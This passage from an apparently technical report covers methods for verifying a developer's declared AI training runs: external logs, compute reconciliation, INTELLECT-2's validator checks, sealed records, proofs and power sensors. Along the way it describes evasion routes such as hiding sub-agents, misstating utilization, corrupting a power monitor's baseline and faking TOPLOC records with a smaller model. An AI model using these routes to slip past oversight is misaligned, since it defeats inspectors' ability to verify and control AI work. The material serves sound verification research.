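The fourth check matches each tool call in the rollouts with records from outside the harness, such as the sandbox host's log, the web proxy's log and bills from other companies. These records are most useful if the developer cannot edit them. The check catches downloads hidden inside scripts, programs that kept running after a rollout, and sub-agents on another company's servers.

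Cankaya and colleagues propose a device for recording a data centre's traffic without relying on the developer's logs. Network taps on every cable to the outside world would compute a hash of the data passing through, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The verifier would receive only the hashes, while the developer would keep the data and produce any part the verifier asked to check. The proposal is a design specification, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

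Taps on outside cables would not record sub-agents running in the same building. To find them, the inspector has to measure how much computing took place.

### Reconciling the declaration with the computation used

Generating a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about 6. The declared run therefore needs

10⁶ rollouts × 20,000 tokens × 32 × 10⁹ parameters × 8 ≈ 5.1 × 10²¹ operations

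The frozen sub-agents generate text but do not train, so they add

10⁶ × 300,000 × 32 × 10⁹ × 2 ≈ 1.9 × 10²² operations

The total is about 2.4 × 10²², nearly five times the declared figure. This check can reveal sub-agents whose logs the developer deleted, if they ran on chips the inspector can meter.

An honestly declared run can also exceed the simple formula's result. The table shows how much each of several ordinary practices would add to the declared run on its own.

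| What the chips did | Operations | Compared with the declared figure |
|---|---|---|
| Generated and trained once on each token | 5.1 × 10²¹ | 1 |
| Also compared each token with all earlier ones (attention) | 6.2 × 10²¹ | 1.2 |
| Also ran three extra forward passes per token during training | 9.0 × 10²¹ | 1.75 |
| Also generated four discarded rollouts for each one kept | 1.0 × 10²² | 2 |
| Also re-read the whole context at every turn | 1.7 × 10²² | 3.4 |
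| Also ran the undeclared sub-agents | 2.4 × 10²² | 4.75 |

The attention figure assumes a model with 64 layers and an attention width of 5,120. For that model, attention adds about 20% to the compute for a 20,000-token rollout, but it would roughly triple the compute for a 200,000-token one. The extra forward passes are common. They recompute the policy's probabilities, run a reference model, or repeat part of the calculation to save memory. Re-reading happens when the harness does not keep the model's stored results between turns. With 20 turns of 1,000 tokens, the model re-reads 190,000 tokens per rollout.

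The inspector can account for most of this from the logs, if they record discarded rollouts and the context of every model call. A more direct method is to have the developer regenerate a sample of rollouts on the same chips, measure the average computing time per rollout, and multiply it by the total number of rollouts.

The measurement has problems of its own. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for the computation a cloud customer has used:

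operations = peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. An H100 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so at 40% utilization the full run takes about 16,900 chip-hours and the declared part takes only 3,600. The developer could explain all 16,900 chip-hours by claiming that utilization was 8.4%. The inspector therefore has to measure utilization too.

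A power meter outside the chips is harder to falsify, but the energy used per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's settings. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden computation a power record could fail to rule out on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, it was 116% of what the chips could do in the declared number format, which is possible because hidden work can use a faster format. A schedule designed to make energy use look normal could hide at least 41%. Under the strictest conditions, in which the verifier could also rerun the declared work, the limit fell to 5.9%.

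At 40% utilization, the sub-agents in the example use about 32% of the chips' capacity. If the A100 limits applied, a power record alone might not reveal them, but the strictest version would.

### Checks on untrusted computers in INTELLECT-2

The company Prime Intellect has already used several of these methods in a real training run. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics and coding problems. Volunteers around the world generated the rollouts on their own computers, and a trusted cluster updated the weights. A volunteer could save money by using a smaller model or by stopping early, so the trusted side checked the submissions:

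- The volunteer's software compares a hash of the downloaded weights with the correct one.
- For each rollout, the software submits a compact record of the model's internal results. A validator feeds the text through the correct model and compares.
- Every response must reach the maximum length or finish with an end token. The model must have given that end token a probability above 10%, which stops volunteers from cutting responses short.
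- The probabilities of the chosen tokens must look like those of text the large model wrote. Text from a smaller model would include many tokens that the large model considers unlikely.
- A fixed formula selects each volunteer's problems, so nobody can pick easy ones.
- Rewards and advantages must fall within set limits, and the file must have the right format.

The validators checked a random sample of the submissions, usually within a minute. If a file failed, the system penalized the volunteer's computer and removed it from the run. Producing the internal record slowed generation by about 1%.

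The error rates come from separate tests of TOPLOC, the method used for the internal record. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reports no false alarms and no missed changes across different models, prompts and chips. For every 32 tokens, the method stores the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, which the validator then recomputes. The limit for acceptance was 38 noticeably different values. Honest runs had at most 28, while runs with a hidden instruction to praise tacos had at least 67.

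Ong and colleagues acknowledge that slight changes to the prompt or weights are much harder to detect. A cheater could also have a small model write the text and then run the large model over it to produce a valid record. Karvonen and colleagues describe such records as proof that a text could be reconstructed. This does not prove that the model generated it, but INTELLECT-2's check on token probabilities helps to show whether it did.

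INTELLECT-2 is of limited use as a guide to inspecting agents, for two reasons. First, volunteers' computers also ran the programs that scored code, and none of the listed checks recomputes a reward, so a false score within the limits could pass. Second, the policy had no tools, so nobody had to check a search result or a sandbox. Jaghouar and colleagues leave tool calls to future work.

An honestly declared run can also use far more computation than a simple estimate predicts. In this run, generation used 4 to 4.5 times as much computation as training, whereas the formula above would put it at one-third of training. Jaghouar and colleagues say that filtering rollouts is a major reason for heavy use of generation. At a ratio of 4.5, the declared run in the example would use about 2.1 × 10²² operations, almost as much as the run with hidden sub-agents.

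### Sealing records while training runs

In INTELLECT-2, the developer checked strangers' work, but an inspector has to check the developer, who controls the weights and the logs. The main response to this problem is to have the developer commit to its records early, by sending the regulator a hash of the new logs, the code and the weights at each update. The inspector chooses which records to see only after the hash is sent. If the developer has changed a record since then, it no longer matches the hash.

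In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) built a system of this kind for language models with up to 2 billion parameters. It signs a record of every update, links the records in a chain, and replays about 1% of the updates. Training took at most 1.19 times as long as it did without the system. The system also records the compiled program that performs the update, which makes it harder to show an inspector code other than what ran. It covers only training updates, so a false account of how a rollout was produced could still pass.

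ReplayAudit does something similar for fine-tuning, and in tests on a 7-billion-parameter model it detected both false reports and skipped updates. Xia and colleagues stress that sealing a record does not make it true. A developer who leaves sub-agents out of the log from the start can still seal that log.

Detailed commitments need not take much space. For the 20 billion declared tokens, TOPLOC's records would fill about 160 gigabytes. *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditing method for commercial language models, stores up to about 1 kilobyte per token, or up to about 20 terabytes for the same number of tokens.

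Zero-knowledge proofs could prove a statement about a computation without revealing the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that a particular model produced an output, proofs that each training update used particular data and weights, and proofs of an overall property of the training. The first kind could confirm that a particular model produced a rollout, and the second could show which advantages were used in an update.

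The amount of computation that proofs require has been the main obstacle. Ong and colleagues calculated that an older system would need about 23 days to prove a single 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. Newer systems can prove a whole answer at once. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) takes 131 seconds to prove the operations it covers in a 13-billion-parameter model, but it tests only the finished weights, not the training steps. It therefore could not distinguish a model trained on 20-turn rollouts from one trained on 2,000-turn rollouts. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that proofs can work for the largest training runs, where enforcement of computation thresholds still relies on developers' own reports.

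### Hidden runs, trade secrets and private reward code

All these checks start from a run the developer has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten's survey of enforcement methods includes chip tracking and on-site inspections as ways to find undeclared runs. But their analysis excludes consumer graphics chips, and volunteers for INTELLECT-2 could generate rollouts on such chips. A developer might therefore run hidden sub-agents on hardware that nobody tracks.

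Sensors can help check known chips. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe around one chip's power supply and recorded the current while the chip was idle or generating text. A program that learned these patterns flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods in which the chip was training. This could expose a training run on chips that supposedly only serve users. It would be less useful for detecting frozen sub-agents, because they generate text too.

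An operator can also corrupt the baseline recordings. In one test, adding 18 periods of training to the 340 periods used to set the alarm threshold was enough to hide training that ran alongside text generation, and the monitor's output showed no sign of a problem.

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a technical body reruns declared work. If it cannot get enough assurance about a group of chips, their owner must turn them off.

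Trade secrets are a more ordinary obstacle, since rollouts and reward code reveal much of how a company trains its models. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes keeping the data inside the developer's building. The verifier would hold only hashes and could ask for random samples. Each side's computers would examine the samples in a sealed environment and release only an answer in an agreed format, such as "the counts match". Both sides' computers would have to agree before anything left the building.

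Cankaya also points out that a mismatch may come from a software fault, so both sides need to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches.

A zero-knowledge version of this idea exists for other audits. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZkAudit, a system in which a developer first commits to its training data and weights, and auditors can later request the result of any function they choose. For a reinforcement learning run, that function could be the program that counts turns. According to the survey, training is much harder to prove than generating an answer, because training is longer, more complex and often random.

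The law will probably have to require developers to give inspectors access to reward code, because developers seldom publish it. Inspectors would also need the seeds or execution records to reproduce a run. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate scientific research and found that 83% had released code but only 38% had released those seeds or records. A regulator could require a hash of the reward code at the start of each stage and let the inspector run that code on stored rollouts in the developer's building. If a model or a person gives the rewards, the developer also has to keep those scores.

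### Which counts are easiest to check

The ranking below starts with the easiest count to check. It is a judgement based on these methods and does not come from a published source.

| Count | Main evidence | What could escape |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Turns and tokens by the policy | Token logs and replay | Rollouts missing from the logs |
| 2. Tool requests by the policy | Token logs and harness records | Text that triggers a tool in an undocumented way |
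| 3. Tokens that enter weight updates | Masking code and replayed updates | Updates missing from the records |
| 4. Episode length | Reward code and recomputed advantages | Unrecorded links between rollouts, or selection between versions |
| 5. Tool calls, including those made by scripts | Sandbox and network records | Services disguised as local files |
| 6. Turns and tool calls by all instances | Sub-agents' logs and metered computation | Sub-agents on chips that nobody meters |
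| 7. Longest chain of turns | Records of which steps used which results | Dependencies that pass through shared files |

Episode length is relatively easy to verify because an inspector can settle questions of credit by rerunning the advantage calculation, though questions of influence also require knowledge of the sandbox. Totals for all instances are relatively hard to verify because omitting a single group of sub-agents can make them far too small. The count of the policy's own turns is easier to verify than these totals, but also easier to reduce by moving work elsewhere.
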